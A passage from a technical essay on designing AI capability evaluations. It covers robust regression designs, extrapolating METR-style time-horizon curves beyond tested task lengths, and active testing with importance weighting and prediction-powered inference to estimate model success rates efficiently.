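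Wiens conceded this in 1992 but preferred to approximate a design that is robust against realistic curves rather than have an exact solution for an "unrealistically sparse" set. He approximates the ideal continuous design by spacing the tests so that an equal share of that design lies between each neighbouring pair. This is reasonable for task length, since a model is unlikely to do much better on 31-minute tasks than on 32-minute ones. Evaluators can build the same judgment into their list by spacing its entries no closer than the shortest gap over which they think success could change much.

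Choosing tests at random also guards against misfit, because a curve cannot have spikes at the tested lengths if they have not been chosen yet. *Jittering and Clustering* (Wiens, 2024) adapts a proposal by Waite and Woods to draw each test at random from a small interval. For a straight line with ν = 0.5, one of its designs draws half the tests between −1 and −0.5 and half between 0.5 and 1, favoring the ends. Its variance term is 2.94 and its maximum-bias term is 2.67. A version with almost all the tests at the ends has terms of 2.67 and 319, so the first design has 10% more variance but avoids almost all of the worst-case bias. On this continuous scale, an even spread has terms of 4 and 1.

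The guarantee holds only before the test lengths are drawn. Once they are fixed, a curve with spikes at those lengths could again mislead evaluators. In simulations, drawing a set number of tests from each interval gave lower and steadier losses than drawing all the tests independently. Evaluators can do the same by dividing the lengths into bands and drawing a set number from each. Keeping the selected lengths private also prevents developers from training on them.

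Another way to avoid infinite losses is to limit the misfit at every length separately, such as by assuming that the true curve is never more than 5 points from its best line. Several statisticians took this approach in the 1970s and 1980s. It is appealing because a limit in points at each length is easy to understand. Under the 5-point limit, a line fitted to the two ends is also never more than 5 points from the best line, apart from noise.

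These designs usually put all the tests at a few extreme points. Wiens objects that this leaves little chance to check whether the working model fits. The objection is fair, because evaluators who assumed a 5-point limit could not discover a 20-point dip in the middle. It also applies to his own designs when ν is small. Evaluators who choose either kind of design should set aside some tests for the lengths in between.

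### Average departures instead of the worst

The worst curve may be implausible even when the list of curves is coarse, so Adewale and Wiens (2006) minimize the average loss over all the allowed departures instead of the largest loss. They search directly for designs with whole numbers of tests.

Averaging the bias term over all departures within the limit, instead of taking its worst value, makes testing only at the two ends look almost as safe as spreading the tests evenly. With 40 lengths and all such departures equally likely, the average is 1.6 for the two-end design and 0.95 for the even one. For the worst departure, the bias term is 20 for the two-end design and 1 for the even one.

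For a smooth quadratic curve like the invented model's, the two-end design's bias term is 5.3, between those extremes. Most departures drawn at random are jagged. Success jumps up and down from one length to the next, and the jumps tend to cancel out across the list. Success rates probably change more smoothly with task length, and a smooth bend distorts the fitted line more because it has the same sign over many neighboring lengths. This danger is greater than the plain average suggests but smaller than the worst case. If evaluators can describe the bends they consider likely, they can compare designs directly on those curves.

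### Outlying and related scores

The theory so far assumes that evaluators fit the line by least squares, which a few wildly wrong scores can distort. M-estimation limits the influence of such scores. Hu and Wiens prove that in large samples, switching to M-estimation leaves the minimax designs the same except for a small change in ν. With normally distributed noise and Huber's standard form of M-estimation, the change is at most 0.11. They compared designs at the two most different values of ν for a straight line and a cubic curve, and the designs were identical after rounding.

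This helps evaluators who record a grader's points or the time a model takes, where a software fault can produce an extreme value. The proof assumes symmetric noise, so it does not cover pass-or-fail scores. For example, if a model succeeds 90% of the time, most of its results are slightly above its average and a few are far below.

Hu and Wiens also show that when the errors might all be correlated to an unknown degree, the best precaution is to place the tests as if the errors were independent. Related tasks still require wider error bars.

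### Pass-or-fail scores

The best design for fitting a logistic curve depends on the unknown success rates, because each test contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing. The information is greatest when p is 50% and close to zero for tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

Suppose evaluators guess that a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour and that its log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), fall by 0.77 each time task length doubles. If the logistic curve is right, the most precise joint estimate of the horizon and the slope comes from setting half the test tasks at the length where the model passes 82% of the time and half at the length where it passes 18%. Under their guess, those lengths are 15 minutes and four hours.

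Now suppose the model's horizon is really four hours. It passes 96% of the 15-minute tasks, which therefore contribute less than a third of the information the evaluators expected. The variance of the estimated slope is twice what they planned for, so they would need twice as many tasks to reach the intended precision.

A common remedy is to design for a range of possible horizons and slopes. Wiens's survey describes designs by King and Wong that minimize the worst-case loss over such a range, using up to nine test points. Other designs average the loss over the range. Both methods protect against a wrong guess about the curve's position and steepness but still assume the curve is logistic.

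To guard against a wrong shape as well, Adewale and Wiens added a departure inside the logistic curve in 2009:

m(x) = σ(θ₀ + θ₁x + ψ(x)).

The effect of ψ depends on the success rate. A departure of 0.4 raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, but a rate of 95% only to 96.6%. Bias therefore matters most at the lengths where the outcome is uncertain, which are also the most informative to test.

The design procedure starts with a guess at the curve. A computer then calculates the average loss over the allowed departures and searches for the design that minimizes it, with a whole number of tests at each length. The usual search method, simulated annealing, moves tests between lengths at random. It keeps changes that lower the loss and also accepts some that raise it, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre design.

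Spreading tests evenly or in proportion to deployment requires no guess about the model's ability, but some tests will be at lengths where the model almost always passes or almost always fails. These tests do little to help estimate the slope. That waste may be worth accepting for a new model whose ability is hard to predict.

### Learning the misfit from pilot data

Evaluators can also run a small pilot and use its results to estimate where the working model is wrong. Slessor, Hu and Kong develop this approach for counts, such as the number of errors in a piece of work, in *Robust Design and Misspecification Detection for Count Models*. They compare the pilot scores with the fitted curve and treat the smoothed difference as an estimate of ψ(x). They then choose the remaining tests to minimize the error this departure would cause. For experimenters without pilot data, they extend Adewale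 and Wiens's averaging method.

Their simulations allocated 40 observations among 80 possible points. The true curve had a bend that typically changed the expected count by a factor of about 1.6. For one standard type of count data, the squared-error loss was 440 with the classical design, 80 with the averaged design and 48 with the pilot-based design. If the working model had been right, the loss would have been 17% higher with the averaged design than with the classical one, and 39% higher with the pilot-based design.

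The benefits are large partly because the bend is large. The researchers also applied the method to a real study of how earthworms respond to a toxic substance. The classical design put 20 observations at two doses, while the pilot-based design used four doses and the averaged design used five. By their own criteria, the robust designs reduced the loss by 16% and 21%, but they did about 16% worse if the simple model was right. These figures are calculations, since nobody knows the true curve for the earthworms.

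None of this evidence comes from testing AI models. Wiens's survey also draws its applications from other areas, such as dose-response studies, clinical trials and field experiments. The mathematics also applies to task lengths and success rates, but the size of the benefit will depend on how far real success curves depart from the formulas evaluators fit.

Slessor and colleagues recommend a statistical test for misfit after the pilot, and consider classical designs suitable if it finds none. But a small pilot will often miss a misfit large enough to matter, so finding no misfit is not a good reason to move the remaining tests to the ends of the range of lengths. The pilot itself should cover the whole range.

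## What if deployment lies beyond the range that can be tested?

Some of the work people want AI to do takes too long or costs too much for evaluators to grade. A company may want to know how well a model would handle a three-month software project, but it is unlikely to set and mark a hundred such projects. The deployment tasks then don't overlap with the test tasks, so reweighting cannot help. Evaluators can only fit a curve to results on the tasks they can grade and extrapolate from it.

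### Extending a straight line

Suppose evaluators fit a line to scores on tasks from one minute (x = −1) to 16 hours (x = 1), on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, x = 2 is about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Let the true success function be

m(x) = 0.70 − 0.15x − 0.06x².

The model then passes 79% of one-minute tasks, 70% of half-hour tasks, 49% of 16-hour tasks and 16% of 500-hour tasks. The curvature c is 6 percentage points in size, less than half of the invented model's. (The invented model's own quadratic cannot stretch this far, because it would give a success rate of −30%.)

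For a symmetric design, the formula for the line's bias, c(τ − x²), also holds outside the tested range. With half the tests at each end, the second moment τ is 1 and the error at x = 2 is 3c in size, or about 18 points, so the line predicts 34% where the truth is 16%. With evenly spread tests, τ is 1/3 and the error is 3.67c, or about 22 points, so the line predicts 38%. Inside the tested range, neither line is off by more than 6 points.

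Even spacing protects a line against curvature inside the range, but beyond the range it gives a larger curvature error and a larger standard error than testing at the two ends. With 100 pass-or-fail tests, the standard error of the prediction at 500 hours is 18 points for even spacing and 11 for the two ends. The choice of design also matters less for curvature error than before. Since τ is at most 1 and x² is already 4, no symmetric design can bring that error below 3c.

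Evaluators can do somewhat better by testing at longer lengths. With tests at two lengths x₁ and x₂, the error at x = 2 is c(2 − x₁)(2 − x₂), which shrinks as both lengths approach 2. But when the two lengths are close together, the slope estimate is less precise, so the noise grows. The table is based on the split of tests between the two lengths that gives the most precise estimate, and total error is the root mean squared error.

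| Lengths tested | Share of tests at each | Error from curvature | Total error, 100 tests | Total error, 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute and 16 hours | 25% and 75% | 18 points | 21 points | 18 points |
| 31 minutes and 16 hours | 33% and 67% | 12 points | 19 points | 13 points |
| 3 hours and 16 hours | 40% and 60% | 9 points | 27 points | 12 points |

Even unlimited testing would leave an error of 6 points, because an evaluator who knew the exact success rate and slope at 16 hours would still not know how much the curve bends between 16 and 500 hours.

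### Designs for extrapolation

Huber's 1975 work includes a worst-case version of this tradeoff. According to Wiens, Huber allowed tests at any point above 0, aimed to predict the value at −1, and considered every function whose derivative of order h + 1 stays within a fixed limit. For h = 1, this limits how sharply the curve can bend. The best design uses only h + 1 test points, from a family called Chebyshev points. In 1988, Huang and Studden corrected an error in Huber's proof, confirmed his result, and derived similar designs for predicting one point outside the range from −1 to 1.

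The limit on bending has to hold all the way to the target, but evaluators can look for sharp bends only among tasks they can test. The designs also make checking difficult. Mong-Na Lo Huang's thesis, *Design Problems in Model Robust Regression and Exact D-Optimality*, considers only designs with the fewest possible points. For a straight line, that means testing at two lengths, which can't show whether the line fits.

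The design changes if the limit is instead that the true curve is never more than 5 points from some straight line, at any length up to and including the target. Tang (1993) proved in *Minimax Regression Designs Under Uniform Departure Models* that the classical extrapolation design of Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which minimizes variance as if the model were right, is also robust to departures of this kind. For a line and a target of x = 2, this design is the 25%/75% split in the table's top row. The prediction is 1.5 times the average score at 16 hours minus 0.5 times the average at one minute. In the worst case, departures of 5 points at the two lengths shift the prediction by 7.5 + 2.5 = 10 points, and a departure of 5 points at the target brings the error to 15 points.

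Fang and Wiens (2000) set two limits on the total squared departure from the working model, one for inside the tested range, as in the minimax designs for interpolation, and one for outside it. The outside limit has to be separate because a small misfit inside the range is little evidence of a small misfit outside it. In the example, the best line over the tested range has a root-mean-square misfit of only 1.8 points there but misses by 22 points at 500 hours.

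Departures inside the testable range distort the fitted line, but a good design can limit this distortion. Departures outside the range add directly to the error. In the worst case, the two errors have the same sign and their sizes add up. Even a design that removed all the distortion would leave the full error from departures outside the range.

### Animals and machines

Wiens compares these designs on an experiment in which 235 animals receive doses of a carcinogen between 1 and 500. The aim is to estimate the effect at a dose of 0.5, as a measure of the background rate, using a cubic curve as the working model.

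| Design | Doses | Animals at each dose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance (Hoel and Jennrich) | 1, 82.6, 342, 500 | 63, 125, 35, 12 |
| Huber, rounded to whole animals | 1, 125.75, 373.3, 500 | 232, 2, 1, 0 |
| Fang and Wiens | Chosen from 47 equally spaced doses | Spread out in clusters |

Huber's design puts nearly every animal at the lowest dose because the target is only half a unit away, in a range 499 units wide. A curve with limited bending can hardly change over so short a distance, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the animals at dose 1. After rounding, only three doses remain, which is too few to fit a cubic's four coefficients. The experiment would give a good estimate at 0.5 if the limit on bending held, but it would provide almost no evidence about whether that assumption was correct.

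If noise were equal at every dose, minimizing variance alone would also put nearly all the animals at dose 1, so Hoel and Jennrich's more even split presumably reflects noisier responses at higher doses. Fang and Wiens's designs partly resemble that split, but they spread each large group over neighboring doses. They can reveal that the model fits poorly at doses between the original four, which the minimum-variance design cannot.

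Extending the range from 1 down to 0.5 lengthens it by 11% on a logarithmic scale but by only 0.1% on a linear one. A limit on bending also means something different on each scale, so evaluators who work with the logarithm of task length should choose their limit on that scale.

Engineers face a similar problem in accelerated life testing. They run parts at unusually high stress so that they fail quickly, then use a fitted model to predict how long parts will last in normal use. Herman Chernoff derived efficient designs for such tests in 1962, assuming the model was known exactly, and warned that "it is not possible to overemphasize the importance of the underlying assumptions." Later designs are meant to work across a range of parameter values, or under departures from the model like those Fang and Wiens allowed. Wiens cites Jerald Lawless's remark that in extrapolation even a slight misfit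 in the model soon cancels the benefit of a minimum-variance design.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted curve in AI evaluation, and people often extrapolate it beyond its data. To build it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

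Locating that crossing point requires some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the suite as nearly saturated.

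Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR advised against taking the number literally, noting that there were few very long tasks and that their durations were often guessed. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes her colleague David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

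Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours concerned the January suite. Longer tasks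 raise that limit, but at this rate of doubling, a suite whose tasks are more than long enough today could be too short again within a year.

Adding tasks can also change what the horizon measures. With the January suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, METR thought the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and concluded that it needed to define the distribution it wanted to measure.

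### The shape of the curve past the longest task

A forecast for longer tasks assumes that the fitted curve keeps its shape. Suppose a model passes 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in its test. Its success rate might follow a logistic curve, with the log-odds falling by 0.77 each time task length doubles. Or the model might have the same 1.4% chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work.

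| Task length | Logistic curve | Constant risk per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 99% |
| 4 hours | 95% | 95% |
| 16 hours (longest tested) | 80% | 80% |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 59% | 57% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 24% | 11% |
| 500 hours (three months) | 8% | 0.1% |

On tasks of up to 16 hours, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Evaluators would need more than 30,000 tests on four-hour tasks to tell them apart. Their 50% horizons are also close, at 56 and 50 hours. But one model would finish about one in 12 of 500-hour projects, and the other about one in a thousand.

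The forecast for a working week is fairly safe here because the week is only 2.5 times as long as the longest test, and because the example treats the 80% as known. In practice, the 80% is also uncertain. If it came from 31 tasks, its 95% interval would be roughly 66% to 94%, and the logistic curve's horizon could be anywhere from about 29 to 190 hours.

Even with a more flexible curve, the forecast depends on an assumption about shape. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a natural cubic spline, which continues as a straight line outside the range of the data. Their results also suggest that equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether the curve has another flat or steep stretch beyond the longest task.

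A few very long tasks would do more to determine the curve's shape than thousands of short ones. In the example, about 65 tasks of 160 hours would usually be enough to distinguish the two curves, but timing one person on each task would take over 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Evaluators who cannot do this can still report the measured success rate on their longest tasks and give the forecast under several curves that fit the data. They can also assume that success does not rise with length, which is a weaker assumption than a particular curve. The model in the table would then pass at most 80% of longer tasks, and the data would set no lower limit.

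### Errors in the human times

The human task times on the horizontal axis can be wrong, as well as the curve. METR's calculation treats each task's time as exactly known, although many tasks have only a few successful human attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

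The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. But the growth rate would be wrong if the error grew with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

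For tasks beyond the tested range, the human times are usually guesses too. An evaluator who wants the success rate for "a three-month project" has to estimate how long the project would take and decide whose time to count. METR's times represent someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a contractor. An experienced employee may finish the same work much faster, so a company that uses its own staff's times would look up the wrong point on the curve.

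### From benchmark tasks to real work

Long projects differ from METR's tasks in more than length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. So features other than length affect whether it passes, and a forecast for longer tasks assumes that the mix of those features stays the same.

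METR gives several reasons to doubt this for real work. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

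The November update tests some of this directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly tried six models on tasks from staff at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. A model can therefore have a week-long horizon on checkable software tasks and still fail at shorter work that needs judgment.

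Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the gap by comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

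The extrapolated horizons come from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Those ratios therefore mix errors in the conversion with the difference between benchmark tasks and office work, so they do not measure the error in METR's own results.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection discussed in Naam's reply to critics. Suppose 15% of the tasks staff give an AI are impossible as stated. The AI must then pass 94% of the remaining tasks to pass 80% overall, which shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.5 on the logistic curve in the table above. If just under 20% were impossible, the factor would be 33. A modest share of faulty requests could therefore explain much of the gap, though it would not explain why the models in Hong's test fell short of an employee.

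Even if longer benchmark tasks show that the curve keeps its shape, it may not apply to a particular company's work. To find out, the company needs to grade a random sample of its own tasks. It can start with tasks that take an hour or two, which are affordable to grade. If the model does much worse on them than the curve predicts for tasks of that length, the company has no reason to trust the curve's forecast for a three-month project.

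## Can test points be chosen adaptively without biasing the score?

A company that grades a random sample of its own tasks gets an unbiased score but spends part of its budget on results it could have predicted. If a model passes nearly every short task, one more short task adds little information. Evaluators can get a more precise score for the same money by choosing mostly tasks whose results are uncertain and updating their choices as scores come in. But uncertain tasks tend to be harder than average, so a plain average of their scores understates the model's ability. Weighting the scores can correct this bias if the evaluators know how likely they were to choose each task.

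### Dividing a budget between strata

Suppose evaluators average the scores within each stratum and weight the averages by deployment share. Write Q_h for the share of stratum h, n_h for the number of tests in it, and σ_h for the standard deviation of its scores, which is √(m(1 − m)) for pass-or-fail tasks. Then

variance = Σ Q_h² σ_h² / n_h.

For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when n_h is proportional to Q_h σ_h, a rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. In the invented example, σ_h is 0.30 for short tasks and 0.49 for long ones, so Q_h σ_h is 0.09 for short tasks and 0.343 for long ones. The variance is therefore smallest when about 21% of the tests are short tasks and 79% are long ones.

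| Test mix (short, long) | Standard error with 500 tasks |
|---|---|
| 80%, 20% (original test, reweighted) | 3.5 points |
| 30%, 70% (deployment mix) | 2.0 points |
| 21%, 79% (best allocation) | 1.9 points |

The plain average of the scores under the best allocation would be about 50%. Weighting the two strata by their deployment shares gives the correct 55%.

In the invented example, matching the deployment mix brings nearly all of the improvement, and the best allocation reduces the number of tasks needed by only another 4%. The best allocation helps more when some strata are much noisier than others. If a model passed 99% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and 70% of deployment tasks were short, it would need 41% fewer tasks than a proportional sample. If a long task costs c times as much to grade as a short one, evaluators should divide the long tasks' share by √c, then rescale the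 shares to total 100%. With c = 4, the best mix in the invented example is 34% short and 66% long.

Evaluators don't know σ_h in advance, so they must estimate it from an earlier model or a small pilot. The estimate can be rough, since even a 40/60 split has a standard error of only 2.1 points. But the pilot can bias the score if its results are counted. Suppose evaluators run ten short tasks, stop if the model passes all ten, and otherwise run 90 more. The model passes all ten 35% of the time and is then scored at 100%, while any worse start is averaged with 90 more results. The estimate for short tasks therefore averages 93% instead of the true 90%. Evaluators can avoid this bias by using the pilot only to set the allocation, then running new tests in every stratum.

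### Active risk estimation

Evaluators can give every input its own chance of selection instead of using a few strata. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) developed this idea for classifiers such as spam filters, for which inputs are plentiful but correct labels are expensive. The method is ordinary importance weighting, except that evaluators choose the sampling distribution q. They draw inputs from an unlabeled pool with probabilities q(x) and weight each result by p(x)/q(x), where p is the distribution of interest. The self-normalised formula then turns the weighted results into an error rate.

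To choose q, they need to know where the classifier is likely to be wrong, and they use its own probabilities for this. Let u(x) be the classifier's estimate of the chance that its answer to x is wrong, and R the average of u over the pool. If the pool follows the distribution of interest, the estimate has the lowest variance in large samples when

q(x) ∝ √((1 − 2R) u(x) + R²).

With an error rate of 2.5%, an email that the filter rates as completely ambiguous is about 28 times as likely to enter the test as one it classifies with certainty. The R² term gives even emails classified with certainty some chance of selection, which the weighting requires. At an error rate of 50%, the rule becomes plain random sampling, so the method mainly helps with models that rarely fail.

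Sawade and colleagues trained a spam filter on older emails and tested it on newer ones, where its error rate was 2.45%. Labeling 70 emails chosen by their method estimated this rate about as accurately as labeling 200 random ones. The method did worse than random sampling with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that is often extremely overconfident. The classifier assigned almost no probability of error to some of the emails it misclassified, so the method rarely selected them.

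### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, reduced this weakness by adding a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the correct answers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the surrogate, and predict the correct answer to each untested input in the pool.
2. Calculate the expected loss of the model under test on each input. For pass-or-fail scores, this is the chance that its answer is wrong.
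3. Draw an input with probability proportional to its expected loss, and obtain the correct label.
4. Record the weighted loss, retrain the surrogate if the budget allows, and return to step 1.

If the pool has N inputs, the budget is M labels, and the input drawn at step m had probability q, its weight is

v = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1].

An input as likely to be chosen as any other gets a weight of 1. With a pool of 1,000 inputs and a budget of 100 labels, an input with twice the average chance of being chosen on the first draw gets a weight of 0.55, and one with half the average chance gets 1.90. The formula accounts for each input being labeled at most once, and if the budget covers the whole pool, every weight is 1. The average of the weighted losses is unbiased however good or bad the surrogate is. In the experiments, a plain average of the selected losses clearly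 overstated the model's error.

Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on the harder CIFAR-100. The surrogate did not have to be more accurate than the model under test, as long as it made different mistakes. In one experiment with only 250 training images, selecting images by a neural network's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and takes less computation than a neural network.

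For pass-or-fail scores with partly random results, a better rule than step 3 is to select tasks in proportion to the square root of their predicted failure probability, rather than the probability itself. Suppose the surrogate gives each task its correct failure probability u, and none of these is zero. Under step 3, a selected task has a weight of R/u and fails with probability u, so its squared weighted loss averages R²/u. Averaging that over the selected tasks gives R, the same as in a simple random sample, so step 3 does not lower the variance. In the invented example, with 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points for selection by u, 2.0 for selection by √u and 1.9 for the best fixed strata. Selecting individual tasks improves on fixed strata only if the predictions contain more information than the strata do.

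### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes too much compute with large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead create the surrogate by putting a few labeled examples in a language model's prompt, then leave it unchanged. The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well for testing the 70-billion version. The researchers could even choose inputs without first running the larger model on the whole pool.

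On four text-classification datasets, with budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error was 32%. Random sampling would need roughly 1.5 times as many labels to match that. One combination, the 70-billion-parameter model as surrogate on a set of movie reviews, failed badly because of wrong labels. Of the 45 reviews with the largest losses, 75% were mislabeled. A good surrogate gives such reviews a small chance of selection, so any that are selected have both a large loss and a large weight. Removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem, but evaluators can do that in advance only if they already have the labels.

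Evaluators normally run a test once, so they can't see how much the estimate would vary between runs. Berrada and colleagues estimate this variation by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses from a single run. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, so they are useful but slightly understate the uncertainty.

These experiments used tasks with a few possible answers and a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of weighting on models that write out their answers. Two versions failed to beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to individual weights becoming very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the model under test.

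Their alternative returns to strata. A small model answers each question ten times, and the researchers sort the questions into five strata by how much its answers disagree. They then set the number of tests in each stratum by

n_h ∝ N_h (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75),

where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and p_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Questions within a stratum have equal chances of selection, so the small model's misjudgments can't produce extreme weights for individual questions. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the constant 0.75 keeps the sampling rates of any two strata within a factor of 1.7. In effect, this is a proportional sample with a moderate shift towards uncertain questions.

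The method saved 15% to 28% of the labels. With GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels where random sampling needed 30. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, sampling proportionally from the strata reduced the squared error by 9%, the full method by 16%, and the ideal allocation by 17%. These figures are noisy, since at a budget of 100 the method appeared to beat the ideal. Still, for current language models, it is more realistic to expect savings of about a fifth than the factor of four from image classification.

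### Aiming the selection at deployment

These studies of language models estimate the average score over the pool. If the pool follows the test distribution P, they estimate the wrong score for deployment, however well they choose the tests. To estimate the score under Q instead, evaluators can weight each result by Q(x)/g(x), where g(x) is the share of draws that go to inputs of kind x. The pool's mix then affects only how they produce g, which they do by selecting each task with probability proportional to g(x)/P(x). For the 21/79 allocation between short and long tasks, with a pool that is 80% short and 20% long, each long task should be about 15 times as likely to be selected as each short one.

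The weights become large wherever the selection rule wrongly neglects a kind of task that is common in deployment. Evaluators can limit them by drawing a share ε of the tests from the deployment distribution, whatever the rule s(x) recommends:

g(x) = (1 − ε) s(x) + ε Q(x).

Since g(x) is at least εQ(x), no weight can exceed 1/ε. Suppose a surrogate wrongly predicts that the invented model passes almost every long task, and the rule gives long tasks only 1% of the draws. Each long task then has a weight of 70, and the standard error with 500 tests is about 20 points. With ε = 0.2, long tasks get 15% of the draws, their weight falls to 4.7, and the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

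The precaution barely raises the standard error if the rule was good. Mixing 20% deployment draws into the 21/79 allocation leaves its standard error at 1.9 points. Unlike clipping, the mixture adds no bias, because the evaluators change each point's actual chance of selection and then use the matching weight.

### Estimates that use only the surrogate

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) drops the weights. It uses the test labels to improve the surrogate, predicts the loss on every input in the pool, and reports the average prediction. A single mislabeled input can no longer dominate the result, and evaluators can pick inputs without randomness, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. If the surrogate made the same predictions as the automatic grader in the earlier example, the estimate would stay at 62% instead of 55% unless the tests changed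 those predictions.

In one experiment, the model under test had learned to read handwritten digits from examples without sevens, but the test pool of 60,000 digits included them. The surrogate estimate was more accurate than active testing or random sampling, but it performed poorly when the researchers left the surrogate unchanged during testing. In another experiment, without such a shift, the surrogate estimate beat weighted estimates from up to 50 labels even though the surrogate had received no test labels. An evaluator can't tell from predictions alone which of these situations applies. When Berrada and colleagues tested language models with fixed surrogates that needed little compute, surrogate-only estimates were mostly much less accurate than weighted ones.

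### Correcting the predictions

Evaluators can use a predictor and still keep the estimate unbiased. Take a pool of N tasks in deployment proportions, with a score yᵢ and a prediction fᵢ for each. By simple algebra,

average of y = average of f + average of (y − f).

The evaluators can calculate the average prediction for the whole pool without any tests, so they only need tests to estimate the average error. Let πᵢ be the known chance of testing task i, and let ξᵢ equal 1 if they test it and 0 if they don't. The ratio ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 over repeated evaluations, which means that

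estimate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (ξᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)]

has the correct expected value for any predictor. Statisticians call this augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW), where the propensity is the chance of being tested. If all tasks have the same chance, the formula amounts to prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 that adds the predictor's average error on a random sample to its average prediction.

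The table applies prediction-powered inference to the invented model, with a random sample of 500 tasks from a large pool.

| Predicted success (short, long) | Average prediction | Average correction | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% (no useful prediction) | 0% | +55 points | 55% | 2.2 points |
| 90%, 50% | 62% | −7 points | 55% | 2.0 points |
| 0%, 100% | 70% | −15 points | 55% | 3.7 points |

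The predictor in the last row is nearly the reverse of the truth, but the expected estimate is still correct. The estimate is noisier because the individual errors are large and vary widely, so the confidence interval is wider. Evaluators can limit the added noise by shrinking the predictions with a coefficient like LACE's β. A predictor based only on length can't do better than the 2.0 points in the middle row, which a stratified sample also achieves. Improving on that requires a predictor that uses other signs of difficulty.

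Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the same estimator to decide which items to test. If evaluators decide separately for each item, they show that

variance = (1/N) {Var(y) + average of (y − f)²(1/π − 1)}.

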